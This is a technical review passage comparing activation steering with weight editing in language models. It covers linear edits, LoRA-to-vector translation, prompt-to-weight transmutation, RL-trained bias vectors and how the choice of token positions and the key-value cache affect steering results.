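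Their better argument concerns what the edit can depend on. A fixed vector has the same effect whether it is added to the MLP's output or to the residual stream immediately afterwards. The site matters when the added vector is computed from the activation there, because an edit after the MLP can use only the MLP's output, whereas an edit after the layer can use the whole stream. Adila and colleagues prove that a linear edit at the later site can approximate a linear edit at the earlier one. The error is small if examples that lie close together in the MLP's output also lie close together in the stream.

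The edit itself is

h′ = h + W₂φ(W₁h)

where W₁ compresses the activation to a few numbers (eight in the main tests) and W₂ expands them again. In the main tests φ does nothing, so the edit is linear. Adila and colleagues add one such edit at every layer and train W₁ and W₂ on examples of the task. This is a much more flexible form of steering than adding a difference of means. Like scaling of the stream, it has no exact weight form in a standard checkpoint.

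They compared it with full fine-tuning, which trains every parameter, and with two methods that train fewer parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrices and trains a small low-rank change to each. ReFT, an earlier method, trains an edit to activations. The six tasks were BoolQ (yes/no reading questions), Winogrande, ARC-Challenge (school science), GSM8K and AQuA (mathematical word problems), and ListOps (nested operations on lists of digits). The table shows the average difference from full fine-tuning in percentage points.

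| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Linear edit after each layer | One fixed vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

The linear edit came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average while training only 0.04% of the parameters. On some tasks it lost more, such as 3.1 points on ListOps with Qwen3-4B. LoRA did better on Qwen3-4B, with about ten times as many trained parameters.

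The last column matters most to anyone who wants a weight edit, because it reports fixed vectors, the only activation edits in the table that fold exactly into a bias. They scored a further 2.4 to 4 points lower. On Llama-3.1-8B, which the table omits, they scored 1.7 points below full fine-tuning.

These results don't establish that the site was responsible. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their gains reflect both the choice of site and the choice to edit every layer. They also ran ReFT at every layer, and it edits the residual stream too, so its much larger losses must have another cause, possibly the constraints it places on its matrices.

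They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 general instructions and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, correcting for length. Full fine-tuning won 11.49% of comparisons, a nonlinear version of their edit won 11.34%, and the better of two LoRA runs won 10.52%. The standard errors are about half a point, so this test gives little evidence that the methods differ.

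### The two forms can express different functions

A trained weight change and an activation edit can score the same without being able to do the same things. Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a layer that takes a number x and outputs x + F(x). The skip path supplies x, and the MLP supplies F(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

Changing the MLP's output weight gives x + αF(x), while a linear edit after the layer multiplies the whole sum and gives β(x + F(x)). Suppose the desired output is F(x) alone, which is 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1. The weight change can't produce this because the MLP contributes nothing at x = −1, so the output there stays at −1 for any α. The activation edit can't produce it either, because matching the desired output at x = 1 requires β = 0.5, which gives −0.5 instead of 0 at x = −1.

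Using both edits solves the problem if the stream has a second, unused dimension. The weight change writes F(x) to that dimension, keeping it separate from x, and the activation edit can then combine F(x) and x in any proportion.

The example depends on keeping F fixed. An MLP with a second unit could compute F(x) − F(−x), which equals x, so its weights alone could cancel the skip path. The result therefore compares a change to one output matrix with one linear edit and doesn't set a general limit on fine-tuning.

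Combining weight changes and activation edits has helped only slightly so far. When Adila and colleagues trained a LoRA change and an activation edit together, both learned much the same thing, so they constrained the two to act in perpendicular directions. They tested this combination on three models and three tasks. It scored highest in three of the nine cases, by at most 0.6 points, tied for first in two, and lost in the other four. Its largest loss was on Winogrande with Llama-3.2-1B, where it scored 59.3% and LoRA alone scored 64.3%.

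### Turning a trained weight change into a vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from a LoRA change that already produces a behaviour and look for a vector that does the same. They multiply the weight change by a strength s, so that s = 0 is the original model and s = 1 is the trained one. For a prompt x, the activation at a chosen layer is then approximately

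h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s·v(x)

where v(x) is the rate at which the activation changes as s leaves zero. This is already a steering vector, but one that applies only to x. Averaging v(x) over many prompts gives a fixed vector v for general use.

Each step adds an error, and Kunda and colleagues bound both. The first comes from treating the response to s as a straight line. For a single behaviour, this error is at most

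½ s² × (the sum, over the activation's entries, of the largest second derivative between 0 and s)

If that sum stays about the same, doubling the strength quadruples the bound. The second error comes from averaging. The mean squared distance between v(x) and v is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between any two activations in the sample and Q bounds how fast v(x) changes with the activation.

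The second error, from averaging, can be much larger than the first, as it is in the one-number MLP. With the gate and up weights at 1 + 0.05s, the output is (1 + 0.05s)²h², and its rate of change at s = 0 is 0.1h². For h = 1, 2 and 4, the straight-line approximation therefore gives changes of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.6 at s = 1. The true changes are about 0.10, 0.41 and 1.64, so the approximation is accurate to within 0.04. But the fixed edit adds the average of the three rates, 0.7, to every output and is wrong by up to 0.94. Making the trained change smaller would not help much, because the relative error from averaging would stay the same.

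Kunda and colleagues use the bounds mainly to design a better starting point. Their procedure, HeRD-Merging, combines several LoRA changes and adds correction terms. It sets the sizes of these terms partly to keep the second derivatives small and to make v(x) vary less between prompts.

The experiments covered three styles of answer: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic, sophisticated language. GPT-5.5 rewrote about 10,000 conversations in each style, and LoRA training on these produced the weight changes. Classifiers judged whether the steered models' answers showed the requested style or combination of styles. With vectors at a single layer, the method averaged 46.4% across three models, compared with 30.3% for the best competing steering method and 27.4% for adding a difference of means. Most of the lead came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the method scored 64.7% and the best competitor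 25.4%. On Gemma-4-E2B the lead was 0.7 points. The competing methods used the settings recommended in their papers, which may not suit these tasks. The classifiers checked only style, so a model could score well with wrong answers.

In the same experiments, Kunda and colleagues applied one set of trained changes both as weights and as fixed vectors at every layer, which is a more useful comparison for translating between the two forms.

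| Model | As weight changes | As fixed vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92.4% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 78.9% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 34.3% |

The translation kept most of the effect on one model and about half or less on the other two. The loss depended on the behaviour as well as the model. On Mistral, the frequency of bullet points fell from 93.8% to 64.7%, while that of analogies fell from 76.0% to 0.3%. Adding a constant vector may be enough to start a list, whereas an extended analogy has to follow the content of the answer. Some of the loss probably has another cause, since a vector at just one layer of Mistral produced analogies 16.6% of the time. Steering every layer at once may have been too strong.

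### Turning a prompt into a weight change

An instruction in the prompt also changes a model's activations, and Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, try to make that change permanent. They build on an exact result for single tokens. Let a be the attention output for some token without the instruction, and a + δ the output with it. If W is the MLP's first matrix, the edited matrix should turn a into W(a + δ). This rank-one change does so:

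ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying the weight update Wδaᵀ/‖a‖² by a gives Wδ, because aᵀa = ‖a‖². Adding δ to the MLP's output bias restores the part of the change that the skip path would have carried. For this token, the edited layer without the instruction produces exactly the same output as the original layer with it.

The next token has a different a and a different δ, so it needs another edit. To get one edit for all tokens, Mazzawi and colleagues collect many pairs (aᵢ, δᵢ) from example texts and minimise the total squared error. The best single bias change is the average of the δᵢ. The best single matrix change is the one that brings ΔW aᵢ closest to Wδᵢ across all the examples, which is ordinary linear regression:

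ΔW = (Σ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The paper presents the first formula as a justification for difference-of-means steering. The formula shows that the mean is the constant with the lowest squared error, but that constant may still be a poor fit, as in the one-number example. Unlike a fixed vector, the matrix part can adapt to the input.

The regression has a unique solution only if the aᵢ span the whole activation space, which has over a thousand dimensions even in small models. With fewer independent examples, many matrices fit equally well but behave differently on new text. Mazzawi and colleagues' method has an optional penalty on large matrix entries to reduce this problem, but they left it out of most of their tests.

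The model in those tests, Gemma 3 1B, has no bias on its MLP output and normalises that output before adding it to the residual stream. Mazzawi and colleagues therefore approximate the bias with a change to `down_proj`, which is practical but inexact. They divide the desired shift by the normalisation's learned multipliers, rescale the target to a realistic length, and again use regression to find a matrix change that approximately produces it.

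| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Edited weights, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up a value in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

The results in the first two rows each used only ten example texts. The edit also removed toxicity from sentences about as well as the instruction did, leaving 6.2% of the rewrites toxic compared with 6.7%, but its rewrites were somewhat less similar in meaning to the reference answers.

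In the dictionary experiment, accuracy fell when the questions were worded differently from the examples used to compute the edit. It dropped from 91% to 42.7% with 32 entries and from 98% to 53% with 16. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Tests of a translated edit should therefore include prompts worded differently from those used to compute it.

### Fixed vectors trained by reinforcement learning

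Both translations lose accuracy when they replace many token-specific changes with one average. Training a fixed vector directly avoids this averaging, because the optimiser adjusts the vector to perform best on the task, whether or not it resembles a fine-tuned model's activations.

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning and froze everything else. The model received a reward when it gave the correct final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format. They compared the result with that of training all the parameters in the same way. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

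| Model | Untrained | One vector per layer | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

On the 14-billion-parameter model, training vectors with about 245,000 parameters in total worked as well as training all 14.7 billion weights. The two smaller Qwen models that Sinii and colleagues tested gave similar results. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning, where the vectors recovered about 70% of the gain from full training.

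These vectors are plain additions at every token, so they fold exactly into biases on `down_proj`. This is the clearest case of a trained result carrying over unchanged between activation edits and weight changes.

The result is weaker evidence about whether a fixed vector can copy a fully trained model, because two models with equal average scores may answer quite different questions correctly. The task may also be unusually easy to improve with a fixed vector. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.9% on the MATH500 benchmark before training and 57.5% with the vectors. Much of this gain probably came from getting the model to use skills it already had and to put its answers in the required format. On the tasks that Adila and colleagues used, fixed vectors fell further behind full training.

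### Do weight edits work better than activation edits?

Two methods published since late 2025 come with evidence that changing weights works better than steering activations. In both cases, the weight method is also less constrained in some ways than the activation method.

#### Contrastive weight steering

This method finds a direction in weight space rather than activation space. A researcher has a model answer simple questions under a system prompt that requests a trait, such as sycophancy, and again under one that requests its opposite. The researcher then uses LoRA to fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, without the system prompts. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's gives the direction, which the researcher adds to the original model's weights at a chosen strength.

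In the paper that introduced weight steering, it often generalised further than steering with persona vectors, which are average activation differences for the same kind of trait. On sycophancy questions unlike the training examples, weight steering changed the substance of answers, while activation steering did less and mainly affected the tone. Another test gave harmful requests, phrased as word problems, to a model trained never to refuse mathematics questions. Weight steering restored refusals, but activation steering based on the same refusal examples did not.

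The data were reasonably well matched, and the researchers did little to optimise weight steering beyond choosing the amount of training by validation loss, so favourable tuning is unlikely to explain its success. However, the two methods differed in flexibility. A LoRA difference comes from gradient training, can alter many matrices, and has an effect that depends on the input, whereas a persona vector is an average that adds the same thing to every activation it edits. Any loss of capability is also uncertain, because the checks for side effects were narrow multiple-choice tests.

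The experiment lacks a control in which an activation edit is trained on the same answers, such as one vector per layer or the linear edit of Adila and colleagues. If that edit also failed on the unfamiliar questions, the case for changing weights instead of activations would be much stronger. As it stands, the finding is good evidence that training on contrasting answers generalises better than averaging their activations.

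#### Steer2Edit

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, begin with ordinary difference-of-means directions, one for each attention and MLP block. They use them to decide which parts of the model to change. A part here is either one attention head's share of `o_proj` or one MLP neuron's column of `down_proj`. With d as the block's direction, part i receives a rank-one change:

ΔWᵢ = λᵢ d kᵢᵀ, where kᵢ = Wᵢᵀd / ‖Wᵢᵀd‖

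The number λᵢ depends on gᵢ, the cosine between d and the part's average output. The method sets λᵢ to zero if gᵢ is close to zero, strengthens parts whose output usually points along d, and weakens parts whose output usually points against it. Suppose the cut-off is 0.2, and the method subtracts it from the absolute value of gᵢ, divides the result by 0.3, and restores the sign. Parts with gᵢ of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.35 then get λᵢ of 1, 0 and −0.5.

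Multiplying the change by the part's input z shows what kind of edit this is:

ΔWᵢz = aᵢ(d·Wᵢz)d, with aᵢ = λᵢ / ‖Wᵢᵀd‖

This method scales outputs, with a separate strength for each head and neuron. This scaling can be folded exactly into the weights, so hooks that apply the same strengths to the same heads and neurons at every token would produce the same model. Any advantage the method has over its competitors must therefore come from the operation, the choice of parts and strengths, or the tokens edited, not from storing the edit in the weights.

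Sun and colleagues report that, at matched performance on other tasks, their method beat the best activation method by 17.2% on refusing harmful requests, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening reasoning. They tested each behaviour on two models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters.

Their extra test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B is especially easy to interpret because one setting of each method reduced capability equally. The unedited model averaged 76.6% on general knowledge, mathematics and programming questions and refused 73.9% of harmful requests. At the matched settings, both methods averaged 76.0% on the same questions, but the weight edit refused 98.2% of harmful requests and block-level activation steering refused 85.4%.

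Other models lost more capability. On Llama-2-70B-Chat, the weight edit raised refusals from 66.6% to 97.0% but lowered the average score on other tasks from 51.8% to 35.7%. Activation steering at a moderate strength raised refusals to 78.9% and lowered the average to 48.1%. Which method is better for this model depends on how much capability a user is willing to give up.

The block-level activation method used the same directions as the weight edit and also acted on every layer. Sun and colleagues measured its results at a range of strengths, so they could compare the methods at similar capability. But the methods differed a lot in the amount of searching and in the freedom to choose parts of the model.

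| Method | Where it acts | What Sun and colleagues searched over |
|---|---|---|
| Steer2Edit | Chosen heads and neurons in all layers | Three settings, up to 250 combinations on Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| Block-level addition | Every block in all layers | One strength |
| Single-layer addition | The stream, a third of the way up | One strength |
| Inference-Time Intervention | Chosen heads, at generated tokens | Two settings, 16 combinations |
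| AUSteer | Chosen attention or MLP units | Three settings, 32 combinations |

The last two rows come from an additional test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, in which the activation methods could also choose where to act. AUSteer is the most similar to the weight edit because it scales individual units at runtime. At a setting that balanced refusals and performance on other tasks well, it refused 77.2% of harmful requests and scored 30.2% on the other tasks, compared with 88.2% and 28.0% for the weight edit. Sun and colleagues point out that each method chose which parts of the model to change, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of editing weights instead of activations.

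Other experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that editing weights is unlikely to be generally better than editing activations. On the same Llama model, AlphaEdit, an existing weight-editing method, raised refusals only from 49.9% to 50.3%. Training a rank-one LoRA change on examples of the desired behaviour had little effect on any of the three behaviours. Full fine-tuning on those examples gave trade-offs similar to activation steering. When Sun and colleagues changed their formula to edit nearly all parts instead of a few, refusals on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell to 0.05% and other scores to 6.3%. The differences among these weight edits are larger than the gap between the best weight edit and the best activation edit.

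#### What a fair contest would have to hold constant

Flexibility also matters when the form stays the same. Adila and colleagues tested a linear edit and a fixed vector, both activation edits trained on the same data and placed at the same point in every layer. The linear edit did 2.4 to 4 points better. A paper that compared a LoRA change with only the fixed vector could easily have reported that weight changes work better than activation edits.

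A comparison meant to rank methods should give each one the same examples, access to the same layers and a similar number of tuning trials. If one method is trained, the other should be allowed training too. The methods should be compared at the same loss of capability, preferably across a range of steering strengths. The winner is the better method for that task and budget, but this doesn't show that it won because it changes weights or because it changes activations. The methods may also differ in the operation they apply or in how many parameters they can adjust.

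Isolating the effect of where an edit is stored requires keeping the edit itself fixed. For Steer2Edit, this means applying the published strengths through hooks on the same heads and neurons. If the hooks act on every token, the two versions give the same results. If the hooks skip the prompt, as in the runtime truthfulness edit, any difference would come from applying the edit to the prompt tokens.

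## Choosing which token positions to edit

A weight edit applies at every token position, including the system prompt, the user's question, the chat template's markers between turns, and the special token that many models place at the start of a text. A runtime edit applies only at the positions its code selects, and most published experiments select only some of them. A weight edit can't copy that restriction, so anyone who plans to reproduce a runtime result by editing the weights needs to know how much the result depended on the choice of positions.

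### Counting positions

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists four common choices: all prompt tokens, the last prompt token only, all output tokens, and all tokens. These names don't specify exactly which tokens to edit.

With a 200-token prompt and a 50-token answer, the model processes positions 1 to 200 during prefill, and its output at position 200 is the first token of the answer. It then processes that token at position 201 to produce the second, and so on until position 249 produces the fiftieth and generation stops. The model never processes the fiftieth token, so it processes 249 positions, not 250.

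| Choice | Positions edited | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 1–249 | 249 |
| All prompt tokens | 1–200 | 200 |
| Last prompt token | 200 | 1 |
| Generated tokens, with the last prompt token | 200–249 | 50 |
| Generated tokens, without the last prompt token | 201–249 | 49 |

A paper could fairly describe either of the last two rows as "generated tokens only". They differ only in whether position 200 is edited, but the model predicts the first word of its answer at that position. If the edit is meant to produce refusals, and the first word largely determines whether the model refuses, the 50-position version may work where the 49-position version fails. In a chat model, position 200 is usually part of the template, such as the marker that opens the model's turn, rather than part of the user's question.

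The difference often comes from a small detail in the code. A hook that edits the last position of every forward pass (one run of the model over its input) edits 50 positions, while one that starts editing only once the model is reading one token at a time edits 49.

Both counts assume that the software uses the key-value cache. Without it, the software runs the whole text through the model again at every step. A hook on the last position edits only the newest token, and its edits to earlier tokens are lost because the model recomputes those tokens without them. A hook that runs only on single-token passes never runs. Even with the cache, that hook never runs when an evaluation scores a ready-made answer in one pass, as many multiple-choice tests do.

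Conversations with several turns add another ambiguity, because the first answer becomes part of the second prompt. If a hook edits only generated tokens, its edits to the first answer remain when the software keeps the cache, but they are lost when the software recomputes the conversation from its text, because the first answer is then processed as prompt text. Editing every token avoids these problems because it treats all positions the same way.

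### What an edit leaves in the key-value cache

Suppose a hook adds αd to the residual stream after layer 10, at position 120 only. The keys and values for position 120 in layers 1 to 10 stay the same, because the model computes them before the edit. From layer 11 onwards, the model computes and stores keys and values based on the edited stream. Every later token that attends to position 120 in these layers then takes in some of the edit, even though the hook edits only position 120.

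Editing all 200 prompt tokens therefore changes 200 cached entries in each later layer, and these remain for the whole answer. Editing only the last prompt token changes one entry per later layer and also directly affects the choice of the first word. Editing generated tokens leaves the cached entries for earlier prompt tokens unchanged and adds changed entries one token at a time.

An edit to the last layer's output affects only the next-token prediction at the same position, because no later layer uses that output. When generating from a 200-token prompt, the software ignores the predictions at positions 1 to 199, so editing all 200 tokens after the last layer has exactly the same effect as editing only the last token.

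In earlier layers, how much of the edit a later token receives depends on attention. If we ignore normalisation, the value vector of each edited token shifts by the same fixed amount. If the edit also doesn't change the attention weights, and the edited tokens have 60% of a head's attention weight, the head's output shifts by 60% of that amount. If only the last prompt token is edited and it has 2% of the weight, the output shifts by 2% of that amount, so matching the larger shift would take an edit 30 times as strong.

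Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, derive the general rule. To replace an edit of strength λ on many tokens with an edit on one of them, the strength should be

β = λ × (total attention weight on the edited tokens) / (attention weight on the single token)

The match is exact only if the attention weights stay the same. An edit shifts the keys, so edited tokens may receive more or less attention, and the error bound grows with the change in attention scores. Zhu and Zhu tested the rule on 100 harmful requests with OLMo 3 7B, comparing single-token edits with a weaker edit over 128 positions. Of the strengths they tried, the predicted one gave the smallest average error in the attention output.

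The rule doesn't give a general conversion factor, because the ratio differs between heads and prompts. The ratio also changes as the answer grows and attention spreads over more tokens, so a strength that matches at the third word of the answer may be far off at the three-hundredth.

Editing every token also affects attention differently from editing only some. When all keys shift by the same vector, all the scores for a given query shift by the same amount. Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so the shift in the keys cancels out, apart from the effects of normalisation and of the position information that models add to keys. When only some keys shift, attention moves towards or away from the edited tokens. Either kind of edit can still change the attention weights by changing the queries.

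### Why a strength can't be carried from one choice to another

Gao and colleagues measured the maximum steering strength for two models under each choice of token positions. They added a difference-of-means vector to the residual stream at one layer and let the models generate up to 32 tokens. They defined the maximum as the smallest strength at which most outputs began to break down.

| Positions edited | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
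|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

A strength of 40 is below the limit of 50 for steering Gemma's output tokens. But storing the same vector in a bias at that strength edits all tokens, and 40 is more than 13 times the limit for that. Conversely, a strength of 2 may do very little to a single token, but the same vector may still work in the weights.

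Dividing the strength by the number of positions doesn't correct for this. The last prompt token is one position and the output tokens are about 31 or 32, yet both choices have the same limit. Prompt tokens seem far more sensitive, perhaps because editing all of them distorts everything the model has stored about the question. Gao and colleagues chose the limits by inspection, as round numbers, so the exact ratios mean little, but rounding can't explain a gap of more than tenfold. The limits also mark the point of breakdown and don't indicate which positions give the best steering.

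The length of the activations matters too. Adding 10 units at a right angle to an activation of length 20 turns it by 27 degrees, but the same addition turns an activation of length 100 by only 6 degrees. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained classifiers to detect concepts such as sentiment and toxicity from the activations of seven models. Classifiers given only an activation's direction did about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only its length did little better than chance. The angle is therefore a better guide to the size of an edit than the number of units added.

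In the Llama and Qwen models tested, the activation vector at the last prompt token had a fairly uniform length across texts in the middle and later layers. Its length varied much more in Gemma, which has been attributed to Gemma's additional normalisation. Adding the same vector to every text is therefore more likely in Gemma to be a strong edit for some texts and a weak one for others.

### The first token

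In many language models, the first token's activation vector becomes many times longer than those of other tokens within the first few layers, and later tokens direct a large share of their attention to it even though it carries little content.

Suppose ordinary activations have length 20 and the first token's has length 1,000. Adding a vector of length 5 turns an ordinary activation by up to 14 degrees but the first token's by only up to about 0.3 degrees, so it has little effect at that position. Adding the same vector in an earlier layer, before the first token's activation has grown, could have a much larger effect.

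Projection and scaling carry a different risk. A few entries usually account for most of the length of the first token's activation vector. If d is also large in those entries, projection can remove much of that length, along with whatever makes later tokens attend to the first token.

The first token attends only to itself, so its activations are identical in every text that begins with it. Activations are likewise identical across conversations for any fixed opening of the chat template. A weight edit therefore changes the keys and values of these tokens in the same way in every conversation. To measure the effect of editing the first token, one can run the all-token hook with and without it, at the same strength and on the same prompts.

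### Padding in batches

Software often processes several prompts in one batch and pads the shorter ones to equal length with tokens that the model's attention ignores. If a batch contains prompts of 200 and 150 tokens and the padding comes at the end, position 200 of the shorter prompt is padding, so a hook that edits "the last position" steers only the longer prompt.

Padding at the start puts the last prompt token in the same place for every prompt, which is why generation code normally uses it. But it also moves the shorter prompt's first real token to position 51, so a hook on "the first four positions" misses it. Editing padding does no harm in itself, so all-token hooks and weight edits are safe in both cases. For any other choice, the steered outputs should match, apart from rounding, when the shorter prompt is run alone and then in the batch.

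### Steering only the start of the answer

If edits persist in the cache and early words affect later ones, editing only a few positions might be enough. Zhu and Zhu tested this with their Prefix Steering method, which starts at the last prompt token and stops after a set number of positions, so a length of one edits only that token. They compared lengths of one and five with steering through the end of the answer, using two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

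The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, and ending a mathematical solution with the answer in either of two formats. Short edits often kept much of the control of continuous steering and reduced accuracy less on general knowledge or mathematics questions, though continuous steering gave stronger control in some cases. On OLMo 3 7B, editing one token generally preserved more accuracy than editing five, but gave less control.

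The formatting tasks are the most surprising. The requested format appears only after the model has written out its reasoning, yet an edit at the start of generation affected the final line. Zhu and Zhu point out that they can't tell from their experiments whether the edit affects that line through the altered activations or through the words the model has already written.

For plain addition, the researchers tried only four strengths, each ten times the one before, and kept the one that gave the most control while retaining at least 80% of the original accuracy on 50 tuning examples. The best strength for continuous steering could lie between two of these values, so some of its apparent disadvantage may come from the coarse steps.

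A vector trained at the last layer gives clearer evidence that words alone can produce much of a steering vector's effect. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a single vector after the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They added this vector at every token, but it changed probabilities most at the first generated token, where it made the word "To" more likely. When they instead appended "To" to each prompt and left the model unedited, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the gain from the vector.

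The effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was weaker, and the favoured word was "Step". When the model always chose its most probable next token, adding this word worked better than adding the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbs later tokens, because it is applied the same way at every position.

For this kind of vector, the choice between 49 and 50 positions matters a lot. A weight edit would affect the choice between "To" and other openings, but a hook that starts only after the first answer token would not, so the hook would probably miss most of the gain on Qwen.

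### Steering only the prompt

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train vectors that edit a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt and stop before decoding starts. The edit works mainly by changing the key-value cache. Training sets both the direction and the strength, so the strength doesn't require a separate search.

In their main test, a model has to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers while still following the user's instruction. The overall score runs from 0 to 2 and combines the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The table gives the best score found for each choice of positions in a search over training settings.

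| Positions edited | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| All prompt tokens | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Last four prompt tokens | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| First two and last two prompt tokens | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

Editing the whole prompt put the concept into the answers most reliably, but it hurt the other two qualities. Editing only two tokens at each end gave the best balance on all three models. These results cover only ten concepts per model, and the prompts averaged 13 to 21 tokens, so four tokens were a fifth to a third of the prompt. In a larger test with 100 to 500 concepts per model, the few-token vectors again beat all-token vectors trained the same way, by 0.02 to 0.13 points.

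The side effects differed much more. On a short version of GSM8K, a set of math word problems, all-token vectors lowered accuracy by 68 to 90 percentage points, while prompt-only vectors lowered it by 18 to 29. With one of the two training objectives, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 6.6% with an all-token vector and to 78.2% with a prompt-only vector.

Part of this advantage comes from weaker steering. In this test, which used prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the prompt-only vectors scored much lower on steering on the two Gemma models, for example 0.36 against 0.66 on the 2-billion-parameter model. On Qwen they did better on both measures, with a steering score of 1.04 against 0.75, so weaker steering can't explain the result there.

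Bao and colleagues warn that an all-token vector can't simply be used as a prompt-only vector, because the best directions for the two differ. For weight edits, the more important problem is using a prompt-only vector at all tokens. Training fits a prompt-only vector to a few positions, and folding it into a bias would apply it to hundreds more, so the good scores above are weak evidence of how it would perform in the weights.

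### Choosing among the generated tokens

Another approach steers only the tokens in the answer that need it. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) limits the share of generated tokens that a method may steer and compares rules for choosing them. All rules use the same direction, layer and strength, so only the choice of tokens differs.

CFP, the simpler of the two rules, steers a token if its component along the target direction falls below a threshold. The other rule, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. It sets the probability of steering to a base rate plus one term for how far the current token falls short of the target and another for the average shortfall of recent tokens, with older tokens counting less.

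Suppose the base rate is 0.3, the current token's shortfall and the recent average shortfall each have a weight of 0.2, and each new token makes up half of that average. If two tokens in a row fall short by one unit, the probability of steering is 0.6 for the first and 0.65 for the second. If the next token is on target, the probability drops only to 0.375, because the average still includes the earlier shortfalls.

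Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reduce toxicity and to induce fear or sadness. When they steered the fewest tokens, their two rules for choosing tokens changed behaviour two to three times as much as random selection or rules based on the model's uncertainty. For fear and sadness, CLABS achieved 89 to 92% of the effect of steering every generated token while steering about half of them.

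They also measured the quality of Gemma's answers to ordinary instructions while steering against toxicity. In the table below, perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and lower values indicate more fluent text. The last column is the share of answers that GPT-5 mini preferred to the unsteered model's.

| Generated tokens steered | Perplexity | Preferred to unsteered |
|---|---|---|
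| None | 23.0 | – |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50.1% |
| Half, chosen by CFP | 24.5 | 57.1% |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% |

The random rule is the most useful comparison because it steers the same number of tokens with the same strength. Choosing the tokens well avoided most of the fluency loss that random selection caused. However, neither rule can be built into the weights.

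### How prompts act on different tokens

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured whether ordinary instructions also affect some tokens more than others. They had a model answer under an instruction, such as one that encourages sycophancy, and then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction. They subtracted the two sets of activations to find how much the instruction changed the activations at each token. The change was large for some tokens and close to zero for others.

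They then trained edits to imitate this pattern. Each edit adds a fixed direction scaled by a number that a small probe computes from the token's activation. The table compares these edits with fixed vectors trained on the same objective. The scores measure how strongly the answers show an undesirable trait, averaged over three traits. All methods are compared at the level of coherence that prompting achieved.

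| Model | Fixed vector, one layer | Token-specific, one layer | Fixed vectors, all layers | Token-specific, all layers | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.4 | 66.8 | 95.8 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 | 74.7 | 91.3 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8 | 60.9 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

When only one layer was edited, adapting the steering strength to each token improved results by 9 to 25 points. When every layer was edited, most of that advantage disappeared, and fixed vectors did slightly better on one of the three models. This is encouraging for weight edits, because a model's biases can store a fixed vector at every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute a uniform edit to the relevant tokens.

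The result may not extend to every behaviour. On formatting instructions, token-specific edits at all layers beat fixed vectors on three of four models. On Gemma-2-2B, they raised compliance to 68.7%, compared with 36.9% for fixed vectors.

### Where the experiments agree and disagree

Zhu and Zhu, Bao and colleagues, and Eshraghi and colleagues used different methods, and all concluded that many tasks don't require steering every generated token. They disagree about which tokens to steer. Steering the last prompt token, a few tokens at both ends of the prompt, and the least aligned words of the answer each worked well in one of the studies, but none of the studies tested all three.

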